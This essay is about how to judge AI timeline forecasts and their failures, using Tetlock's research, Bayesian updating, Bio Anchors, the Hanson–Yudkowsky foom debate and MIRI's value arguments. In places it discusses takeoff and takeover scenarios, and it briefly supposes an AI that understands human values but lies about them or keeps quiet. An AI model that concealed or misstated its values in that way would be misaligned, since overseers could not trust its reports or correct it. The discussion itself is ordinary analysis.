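Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, saying the data could help competitors. METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, used available data to argue that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. METR's and Naam's findings could both be true, since METR measured progress on well-specified tests and Naam looked at messier work at a different company.

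Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the revision for coming too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asked why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Yudkowsky made the same complaint, but part of this version can be checked because Anthropic's estimate has a date. That estimate should have moved the project's forecast before November, though by less than METR's report did, since Anthropic has an interest in how its models look. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

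### Telling learning from drift

A reader judging a series of revisions should first convert them into probabilities for one milestone by one date. For example, Lifland gave somewhat more than a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2036 in 2021, and about 20% in July 2022. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies a chance of more than 50% by 2036. The milestones differ slightly, but his probability clearly rose. Waiting could not have caused the rise, because the passage of uneventful time lowers the probability for a fixed date.

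Repeated changes in the same direction can also be a sign that a forecaster is updating too slowly. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's AGI median moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, five moves earlier in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in sixteen. That is only suggestive, because a single long surprise about the speed of AI progress could explain all five. Lifland has said that he started with a rule of thumb that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines. If the rule made him discount good arguments, he was updating too slowly. He has also written that he forgets exactly why he made two of the changes. A sentence of explanation at the time of each change would have let readers see whether he was responding to new evidence or slowly giving up a bad assumption.

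He has since moved his date in both directions, as has Kokotajlo. That makes steady drift less likely, though a forecaster who follows prevailing opinion would show the same pattern. Forecasters are easier to judge if they said in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move to earlier dates if benchmark trends kept up their pace or AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and to later ones if revenue only doubled. He had expected benchmark progress to slow, but it didn't, and in April he moved earlier, as he had said he would.

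The timing of a revision also matters, because people protecting a failed prediction tend to move the date when the deadline arrives. Kokotajlo moved his median later during 2025, when it was still more than two years away, and gave reasons unrelated to an approaching deadline. Readers can also check the dissenting forecast in FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) against events without relying on a later summary, because the company has kept the page as originally published.

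Readers will soon be able to apply these tests to the November forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the months, and 40% on later dates. If nothing else changes their view, their probability for 2027 should fall with each month of that year that passes without one.

| Date, with no Superhuman AI Researcher yet | Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 |
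|---|---|
| Start of January 2027 | 60% |
| End of March | 53% |
| End of June | 43% |
| End of September | 27% |

By the end of June the median will have moved to 2028 or later, and journalists may well report another postponement. The forecaster would not need to explain that change, but one who still said 60% at the end of September would need to name the new evidence that had kept the probability that high.

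## Judging the explanations given for a failed forecast

When a predicted event doesn't happen by its deadline, forecasters rarely just say they were wrong. Most offer an explanation, and sometimes it is a good one. An outside event may have intervened, or the theory may have been sound except for one detail. But a clever person can explain away almost any failure, so readers need a way to tell which explanations deserve credit.

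### Tetlock's list of defences

The best-known study of such explanations is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock recalled watching political advisers on the left and right rationalise their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. He decided to track experts' accuracy, and over almost twenty years he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. He typically asked an expert to divide ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

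Tetlock also followed the experts in real time to see how they reacted as events seemed to confirm or contradict their forecasts. He wanted to know which defences they used when they were wrong, whether the defences preserved their confidence, and how rational this was. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2012), first printed in 2002, describes this work. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book, lists seven defences.

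| Defence | When it deserves credit |
|---|---|
| The forecast was never fairly tested, because its conditions were not met | The forecaster stated the conditions at the time |
| An unlikely outside shock intervened | The shock was hard to foresee and clearly changed the outcome |
| It almost happened | Evidence from the time shows how close it was |
| Only the timing was off | The forecaster gives a new date and becomes less confident in the theory |
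| The subject is hopelessly unpredictable | The forecaster had said so, and had avoided extreme probabilities |
| It was the right mistake to make | A false alarm really was cheaper than a missed warning |
| It was just bad luck | The forecaster's other predictions came true about as often as they should have |

Tetlock sorted the experts using two labels from the essayist Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. Hedgehogs relied more on the defences. When events went their way, they adjusted their beliefs by 80% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. When events went against them, they adjusted by only 19% of that amount, and some became more confident after being wrong. The corresponding figures for foxes were 60% and 59%.

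Hedgehogs also made less accurate forecasts than foxes, and Tetlock checked whether their excuses could account for this. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, only implausibly large amounts closed the gap. Collins adds that forgiving "right mistakes" did not close it either. Any single excuse might have been true, but a reader who accepted all the reasonable ones would still have ranked the foxes ahead.

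### Testing an excuse

A reader should first check whether the original forecast mentioned the excuse. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, could fairly cite a substantial deliberate slowdown, because they named that condition in advance. An explanation first offered after the failure might also be right, but the forecaster could have found one for almost any outcome, so it needs support from someone else. The forecaster's memory is not enough, since the experts Tetlock studied tended to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate.

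Another test is whether the forecaster would accept the same excuse from an opponent. Many of Tetlock's experts said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but hardly any said so of a rival's. Anyone who wants credit for near misses should also give up some credit for successes that nearly failed.

Near misses are especially hard to judge because a detailed story about how something could have happened makes it seem more likely. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%. Foxes, the more open-minded experts, did worst, with an average total of 209%, so open-minded readers may be the easiest to persuade that a failed forecast came close.

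An excuse for a failed forecast should usually change how the forecaster makes later ones. Someone who says politics is unpredictable has a reason to be less confident from then on. If they go straight back to giving 95%, they don't believe their own excuse. Bad luck can also explain only so many failures. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events should expect one to fail. If five fail, luck is a poor explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly in only about one in 600 such sets of ten.

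The defense that a forecaster made "the right mistake" can justify a warning without justifying the probability that came with it. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance may reasonably call for precautions, but shouldn't say 60% to get people's attention. If they said 10% and the disaster didn't happen, they hardly need an excuse, because they had said it probably wouldn't.

### What "only the timing was off" should cost

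The timing excuse matters most for AI forecasts because so many of them concern dates, and it is often partly right. The psychologist Lakens explains that researchers never test a theory in isolation, because they always need further assumptions to get a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, either the theory or one of those assumptions may be wrong.

Probability theory shows how to divide the blame for a failed forecast between a theory and an assumption used with it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a theory, such as that current methods will lead to AGI, and a separate 60% chance to an assumption about how quickly this will happen. An event has a 90% chance of happening by a certain date if both are right, and a 10% chance otherwise. The date passes without the event happening.

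| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that the event fails to happen | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory right, timing right | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Theory right, timing wrong | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| Theory wrong, timing right | 30% | 90% | 41% |
| Theory wrong, timing wrong | 20% | 90% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the two columns before it, divided by the total chance of failure, which is 66%. The theory's probability falls from 50% to about 32%, and the timing assumption's falls from 60% to about 45%. The excuse that the theory was right and only the timing was wrong rises from 20% to 27%, but the theory is now probably false. A forecaster who offers the excuse and still gives the theory 50% has updated too little. One who made only 19% of the required change, like Tetlock's average hedgehog, would still give the theory about 47%.

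People who start out more confident in a theory can reasonably put more of the blame for a failed forecast on timing. If the forecaster had given the theory 90%, the same failure would lower it only to 81%, while the timing assumption would fall from 60% to 23%. A believer and a sceptic can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same missed deadline.

Repeated failures should bring them closer together. Suppose that after each failure the forecaster sets a new date, based on a new timing assumption that again has a 60% chance of being right. Failure has a 42% chance if the theory is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong, so each failure multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.47 (0.42 ÷ 0.90).

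| Missed deadlines | Theory started at 50% | Theory started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 81% |
| 2 | 18% | 66% |
| 3 | 9% | 48% |

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos considered a similar problem in the 1970s. When a prediction fails, scientists often protect their central theory by changing one of the assumptions around it, and Lakatos thought they were often right to do so. He called the change progressive if it led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if it only explained away the failure.

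In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. They later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Both assumptions were reasonable to try, because astronomers could use each one to work out where to look.

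"I was early" can pass the same test if the forecaster says what should happen next, and by when. A forecaster who misjudged the speed of progress might give a corrected estimate and use it to predict next year's results. Without a new prediction, no future evidence could count against the theory.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich's forecasts fail nearly all of these tests. In *The Population Bomb*, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich also wrote that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, according to Luu, who relies mostly on Wikipedia for Ehrlich's record. The better crop varieties and farming methods of the Green Revolution greatly increased India's harvests, and Indians' average calorie intake rose over the following decades even as the population doubled.

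Calling the Green Revolution an outside shock is a weak defence of Ehrlich's famine forecast. Farmers in India were already planting the new wheat when *The Population Bomb* came out, and Ehrlich had explicitly denied that a crash programme could prevent the famines. He would have a much better defence if he had written that the famines would come unless harvests rose sharply.

Ehrlich said in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", and he kept warning of overpopulation until he died in 2026. Luu had expected him to argue instead that his warnings had helped to avert the crisis, or that the world had been lucky. Ehrlich's response is the timing excuse, but the several deadlines he had missed by then should have made him less confident.

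He did admit one failure, though he softened it. In 1971 he had said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He later conceded that he would have lost the bet, but added that England was "having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else". Problems that every country has don't show that his forecast was nearly right.

In his 2010 book *Future Babble*, which Luu cites through Wikipedia, the journalist Dan Gardner accuses Ehrlich of taking credit for predicting AIDS and global warming while rarely acknowledging his mistakes about famine and shortages of materials. Ehrlich had described global warming as one of several scenarios. He had also predicted that overcrowding and hunger would help disease spread, which is not how AIDS emerged. Forecasters who count such loose matches as successes also have to count loose mismatches as failures.

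Calling a failed forecast the right mistake to make is a good excuse only when acting on the false alarm does little harm. Ehrlich's forecast is hard to excuse this way. He wanted to stop sending food aid to countries he considered hopeless, including India. Gardner thinks India and Egypt would almost certainly have suffered famines if governments had followed this advice.

### When being early is no defence

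Some of Ed Zitron's readers say that he "isn't wrong, he's just early". Luu quotes a friend who had seen this defence in discussions of Zitron's claim that AI models weren't improving, where it makes no sense. Zitron wrote in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". These are claims about the past, so later events can't make them true. His prediction that language models had little room left to improve isn't early either, because they have already improved and a future plateau wouldn't undo that.

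The defence makes more sense for Zitron's financial predictions. AI companies could still lose most of their value, and investors who warn of bubbles often get the year wrong even when they are right about the crash. But Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, their models could still do what they do now. So a crash would support Zitron's view of the business but not his view of the technology.

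Anyone who excuses Zitron's failed predictions as merely early should also excuse those of the optimists he mocks. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011, and his admirers can call that early too. Luu notes that futurists with very poor records can often say that a quarter of their predictions came true and just took two to twenty times longer than expected. Some of Zitron's defenders reply that other people overhyped AI and were wrong, which may be true but doesn't make his predictions any less wrong.

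Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction about AI and programming was mainly about timing. At the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 10 March, he said he thought that "in three to six months" the world would be one where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. The deadline for the first claim was 10 September 2025. The second is harder to grade because "may" also covers the case where it doesn't happen.

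Company leaders gave these figures for the share of code that AI wrote:

| Date | Company | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | more than 25% of new code |
| April 2025 | Google | well over 30% of new code |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | perhaps 20–30% of the code in its repositories |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | 90% on many teams |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Google, for example, counted code in which engineers had accepted AI suggestions, while Microsoft gave a rough estimate. All the figures came from executives who sell AI products and had little reason to understate AI's role. Even so, Google and Microsoft would have had to roughly triple their shares within five months to reach 90% by the deadline, and neither reported anything close to that. Amodei's claim was therefore wrong as a forecast about programming in general.

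In October 2025 Dario Amodei defended his March forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with, though not on every team. This defence narrows the forecast from code in general to code at companies that had adopted AI unusually quickly. He hadn't included that limit in March, when he was answering a question about jobs in front of a general audience. He probably wouldn't accept the same defence from a sceptic who had predicted that AI would write very little code and then pointed to a cautious bank.

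Amodei could also say that he was early, since the share of code that AI writes has kept growing. That would be a fair defence of his broader theory that AI will take over most coding. By the calculation above, someone who had been 90% sure of that theory should have lost little confidence in it in September 2025. But by the same calculation, the failure was mostly due to the timing assumption. A reader deciding how much to trust Amodei's next date should therefore count this as a clear miss, even if they agree with him about where the technology is going.

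### Tracing the error in Bio Anchors

Forecasters give the most useful explanations when they state exactly which assumption was wrong and by how much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, made this possible because she built her forecast from separate numerical assumptions.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do what people can. Nobody knew, so she weighted several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it. She combined the two to get a probability for each year. In 2022 she revised her forecast.

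| AI arrives by | Cotra's 2020 report | Cotra's 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 25% | about 50% |
| 2050 | nearly 50% | about 60% |

The report also gave about a 20% chance that such AI would not arrive until after 2100. Her median date was in the early 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes as roughly twenty years too late. That date is still far off, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed, but several of its assumptions were about yearly growth, which researchers could check after five years.

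In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with measurements by Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten applied most of Crox's criticisms to Cotra's report as well. Cotra and Davidson had both been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But they left out the increasing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods that let researchers get the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed that efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a tripling.

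This difference compounds quickly. According to Epoch AI, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year. Combined with a yearly tripling in efficiency, that makes effective compute grow almost 11-fold a year. With Cotra's 30% efficiency gain, it would grow only 4.7-fold. Effective compute would increase ten-billion-fold in about 10 years at the faster rate and about 15 at the slower one.

Cotra relied on a source whose figure was too low, then lowered it further. The source was mainly a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much less computation researchers needed each year to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose by 68% a year. Cotra thought progress on such a narrow task would overstate progress towards more general AI, so she lowered the figure to about 30%. Later research showed that efficiency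 improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and AlexNet's task had become easy. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and her source accounts for the rest.

This explanation does well on the tests that Ehrlich's failed. Cotra had warned in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. She also expected many readers to change her figure. The correction relies on other people's measurements, and the new figure implies that efficiency should keep tripling each year. Because anyone can check that new prediction, the rescue can count as progress in Lakatos's terms.

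But this doesn't show that the whole model was right. Astral Codex Ten argues that the biological anchors have held up too, because they match how much AI has improved and how far it still seems to have to go. That judgment is partly an impression, and no measurement of growth can show how much computation human-level AI needs. Yudkowsky had objected that the anchors themselves were plainly invalid, and the post-mortems don't settle that dispute. Cotra deserves credit for seeing that growth in computation would drive progress, but much less for her estimates of how much computation AI would need.

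Some of her defenders object instead that critics quote her median and leave out the spread. Yudkowsky, for instance, has ridiculed the 2050 date as crazy in retrospect. Suppose a rival forecaster in 2020 had a median of 2040. If AI of the kind Cotra described arrives by then, this will favour the rival by only 2 to 1, because the rival gave it 50% and Cotra gave it 25%. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Cotra by 1.5 to 1. An arrival before 2030 would count against her more heavily, since she gave those years much less probability. But a critic who cites only "the 2050s" makes it sound as if she had ruled out an arrival by 2038, when she had given that about a one-in-five chance.

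## Disputes over what a past claim meant

In many arguments about AI forecasts, people can't agree on what the forecaster predicted. If a claim came with no number or resolution criteria, its author and its critics can both read later events as support for their own views. This differs from a dispute over an excuse for a failed forecast, where the forecaster at least accepts that the forecast failed.

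### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event turned out find it hard to judge fairly how things looked beforehand. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. He didn't tell one group the result, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened, so most of those groups heard something false.

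Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students who believed one of the other outcomes had happened also rated that outcome as more likely, and students picked out different details of the account as important depending on which outcome they believed. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they hadn't heard the result, they still leaned towards it, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

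Hindsight also affects people's memories of their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Mao. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. Hindsight can therefore bias a critic rereading an old essay, as it did participants in the Gurkha study, and a forecaster explaining what they meant, as it did these students.

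### What Hanson and Yudkowsky said

The best-known AI dispute of this kind concerns the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later essays. They used "foom" to mean a sudden takeoff, in which one AI becomes far more capable than everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

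Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would use each improvement to find the next. People have used their brains to improve their tools and knowledge, but they couldn't redesign their brains. He thought the AI's self-improvement would either stall or explode, because steady growth would require the returns to diminish at just the right rate. Hanson replied that economic growth had sped up suddenly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that one more factor that helps growth was unlikely to cause a fourth jump.

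The central question was whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson's rough estimate of the probability was less than 1%, and Yudkowsky's was more than 10%. If it happens, it will favour Yudkowsky by more than ten to one. But they set no deadline, and even if AI's whole development turned out to be gradual, that would favour Hanson by only 1.1 to 1, taking their forecasts as 1% and 10%.

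Even this claim needs interpreting. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "hand-coded" to distinguish AI from emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains. A fair reader would therefore apply the forecast to trained networks, although a literal reader could object that engineers train today's AI on data instead of writing its abilities by hand.

Most of the later argument has been about smaller claims, to which neither man attached a number.

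| Topic | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams | Useful tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users (2008) | One project could pull far ahead of the world (2008) |
| Computing power | Most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people use old methods on a larger scale (2011) | A well-designed mind of roughly human ability could probably run on a desktop computer (2008) |
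| Data | It is reasonable to think that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little (2008) | Intelligence is the ability to learn things, and a store of sentences isn't knowledge (2008) |
| General methods | Powerful new insights into the design of minds are rare (2011) | Intelligence is mostly about architecture, the design of the mind, which depends on deep insights (2008) |
| Cyc | An impressive start (2008) | Hopeless (2008) |

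Cyc is a project to give computers common sense by having people enter facts in a logical language. Hanson admired its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowledge was nearly as important as Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, believed. Yudkowsky answered, "You can't get knowledge into a computer that way. At all."

Hanson supported his view of small teams with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose group demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He had the right vision, skilled staff and a long head start, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

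### What happened to each claim

Yudkowsky thinks he "came off better" in his debate with Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that reviewed the book of the debate about fifteen years after it began, concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. For each claim, it compared how much the following years would have surprised each man's followers. Christiano divided the credit between the two, although *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, says he took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson.

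Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson had written in a comment that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing. This was one of the few claims in the debate that clearly ruled something out, and it failed when language models learned from ordinary text without Cyc. Cyc's owner still has customers, and people can check Cyc's reasoning more easily than a neural network's, but Hanson's prediction was about which kind of AI would be feasible first.

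Hanson thought brain emulations were slightly more likely than not to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so Yudkowsky looks better here too. He deserves only modest credit, because both men were very unsure about dates.

Hanson was closer to the truth about computing power. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, owed much of its success to graphics chips that let its creators train a far larger network than before. Over the next eight years, the computing power used to train AI models doubled about every six months. In 2013, Yudkowsky still expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware".

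His remark about the desktop computer is harder to grade. He suspected that the right design could run on a 2008 machine, or perhaps one from 1996, and called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it". He was describing what was possible, not what people would do, so the size of today's data centres doesn't prove him wrong. He has since blamed the need for so much computing power on researchers' limitations. The errors in Cotra's forecast showed that better algorithms also mattered a great deal.

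**Small teams.** Christiano sides with Hanson against Yudkowsky on the role of small teams in an AI takeoff, because leading AI projects now cost billions of dollars and sell their products to the world. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Christiano answered that fewer than ten people had built it, but that GPT-2 was nowhere near capable of taking over the world. Yudkowsky's claim was about the team that sets off the takeoff, so the size of earlier teams can't show whether he was right, though the rising cost of AI makes his scenario look less likely.

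Yudkowsky has said that Hanson didn't expect anything like GPT-3 to exist, and that he himself had argued in their debate that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". The LessWrong grader searched the book of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but until someone finds it, his memory is weak evidence that he did.

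Yudkowsky wrote in his debate with Hanson that deep insights matter most. If he meant that a simple design would master many subjects, language models support his view, and Christiano gives him clear credit for expecting very general systems. If he meant that progress would come in a few leaps, the hundreds of small improvements behind GPT-4 support Hanson. Some of the grader's readers disputed even that, including one who attributed most of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, to more computing power and the engineering needed to use it. Yudkowsky's 2008 example of a deep insight was Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how causes make their effects more or less likely. Language models are not built on them.

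In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view that an AI with the right design could do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed for fast progress in narrow tools. Language models then became the most general AI systems by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Christiano thinks Hanson won this dispute, while the grader thinks neither man stated his position clearly enough to win.

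**Sharing between AIs.** The two judges interpret the same facts differently. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs would struggle to pass on what they had learned, because their designs differed and even identical AIs would form their own concepts. Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to become easier. The grader judged that Hanson was clearly right, since most systems now use one design, the transformer, and engineers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal settings. Christiano sided with Yudkowsky, because companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Averaging usually works only if the networks began as copies of the same one. Hanson was right that designs would converge, but whether AIs can "share" what they know depends on what the word means, and neither he nor Yudkowsky defined it.

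Christiano also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Hanson did. That may be fair to their views as a whole, but in their 2008 debate both men said that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century.

### Why asking who was less surprised is a weak test

To judge whether events should have surprised Hanson or Yudkowsky more, a grader has to guess what probabilities each man would have given them. Small changes in these guesses can reverse the result, as in the following example, which uses numbers that neither man gave. Suppose a grader guesses that Hanson would have given 60% to computing power becoming central to AI progress, and Yudkowsky 20%. That favours Hanson by 3 to 1. The grader also guesses that Hanson would have given 40% to leading AI projects ignoring Cyc, and Yudkowsky 96%, which favours Yudkowsky by 2.4 to 1. Together, the two results favour Hanson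 by 1.25 to 1. But if the grader raises Yudkowsky's 20% to 30%, they favour Yudkowsky by 1.2 to 1.

In the Olympiad bet, by contrast, Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote down their probabilities in advance, so nobody has to guess what either man believed.

The grader also chooses which claims to count and how to divide them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson one win because AIs can share what they have learned and another because improvements to one AI help others. Both depend largely on AI designs becoming more alike, so they are closer to one success than two. The author also suggests that someone who weighted Cyc heavily could call the debate a draw.

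During the debate, Hanson commented on a list Yudkowsky had posted of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He wrote that scoring forecasts properly required a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same things. Without those, people would be "stuck trying to guess" what the forecaster had in mind. Most of what he and Yudkowsky wrote that year also lacks them, so readers have to guess what the two meant.

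One reader of the LessWrong post distinguished the skill of forecasting from the astrologer's skill of writing things that people will later interpret as correct predictions. That is too harsh on Hanson and Yudkowsky, who were trying to explain their reasons rather than build a track record. But a reader who wants to know whom to trust can learn only a little from comparing the two men.

### Understanding human values and caring about them

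A similar dispute concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which has long argued that making advanced AI safe is extremely hard. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 was evidence against part of MIRI's case. GPT-4 usually gave a sensible answer when people asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and it generally did what they meant, even if their literal words suggested something else.

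MIRI's defenders reply that MIRI expected a capable AI to understand human values and thought the hard part would be making it care about them. An AI could understand what people want without caring about it, as a swindler does with his victims.

Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. His argument is about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of giving a machine an explicit measure of how good or bad each outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide this measure, because an AI could understand human values and still lie about them or keep quiet. But GPT-4 states its judgments when people ask, so Barnett thinks value identification is turning out to be easier than MIRI expected, even if nobody knows how to make an AI care about the measure.

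Several of the older texts support him. In a 2007 essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throwing her out of it. He wrote, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," which places the fault in the request. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional portrayal of AI.

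Other statements support MIRI's reply. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that building systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" wasn't enough, because the systems would also have to pursue those goals. But on the whole, MIRI treated both getting AI to learn the right goals and getting it to pursue them as hard. Soares said in the 2017 talk that most of the critical work lay in designing a way for AI to learn values and in making sure that it pursued what it had learned. Anyone who now says that MIRI worried only about making AI care is leaving out its concern about how AI would learn values.

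The texts don't specify how good the measure had to be. Barnett thinks one as good as an ordinary person's judgment would be enough, and points out that the 2007 essay was about what "you" want, not about some ideal morality. But MIRI also warned that a powerful AI would push any measure to extremes, where small errors could become disastrous. A 2017 description of the problem called for a function that could take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions are little evidence of whether its judgments would stay reliable at those extremes. The answers count against the story of the broom, but they don't show that anyone has solved the problem as MIRI's most demanding texts described it.

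A less famous remark is easier to judge. In 2010 Yudkowsky approvingly repeated a line that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". AI systems have handled English well for several years without controlling Earth's destiny, so the remark now looks wrong. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early, and that this changed some of their views. Barnett suspects that this mistake explains part of the disagreement. If AI had learned to understand people only just before it became dangerous, nobody would have had time to use that ability to make it safer.

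### A procedure for contested meanings

A reader can settle some of these disputes, or at least narrow them, in five steps.

1. Use only text from before the event, and check its date. Hanson's remark about hardware comes from July 2011, so it predates AlexNet, but it isn't part of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky's "Car Design Cortex" doesn't count unless someone finds it in a text from the time. The sentences around a quotation matter too. Just after his remark about hardware, Hanson attributed most recent successes to combining many small contributions, which fits the quiz-playing program Watson better than a single large network.

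2. Ask what the claim ruled out. Hanson's comment about Cyc ruled out AI that could use ordinary writing long before it could use Cyc's database. Yudkowsky's remark about desktop computers ruled out almost nothing that anyone could observe, because he didn't say that people would find the right design.

3. Find out what a rival predicted at the same date. If both sides expected the same thing, neither should get credit over the other, as with the 2008 estimates of when AI would arrive. Barnett's dispute is harder to judge partly because he quotes no critic from before 2017 who predicted that AI would soon give sensible answers to moral questions.

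4. Have people who don't know the outcome interpret the claim. They should read the passage without its author's name and list the events that would count against it. This is difficult now that nearly everyone has heard of chatbots, but interpretations from the time can help. Kaj Sotala's summary of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate dates from January 2013, before most of the evidence came in. He took the main disagreement to be whether a single AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, and by that reading the main question is still open.

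5. Accept "undetermined" as a verdict. A grader who insists on a winner for every claim will end up grading their own interpretations.

These steps also help with claims that events are only beginning to test. The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic could easily start another argument about the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky's admirers can call it the start of the takeoff he described, and Hanson's can answer that it happened at a huge company with close rivals, after years of gradual progress.

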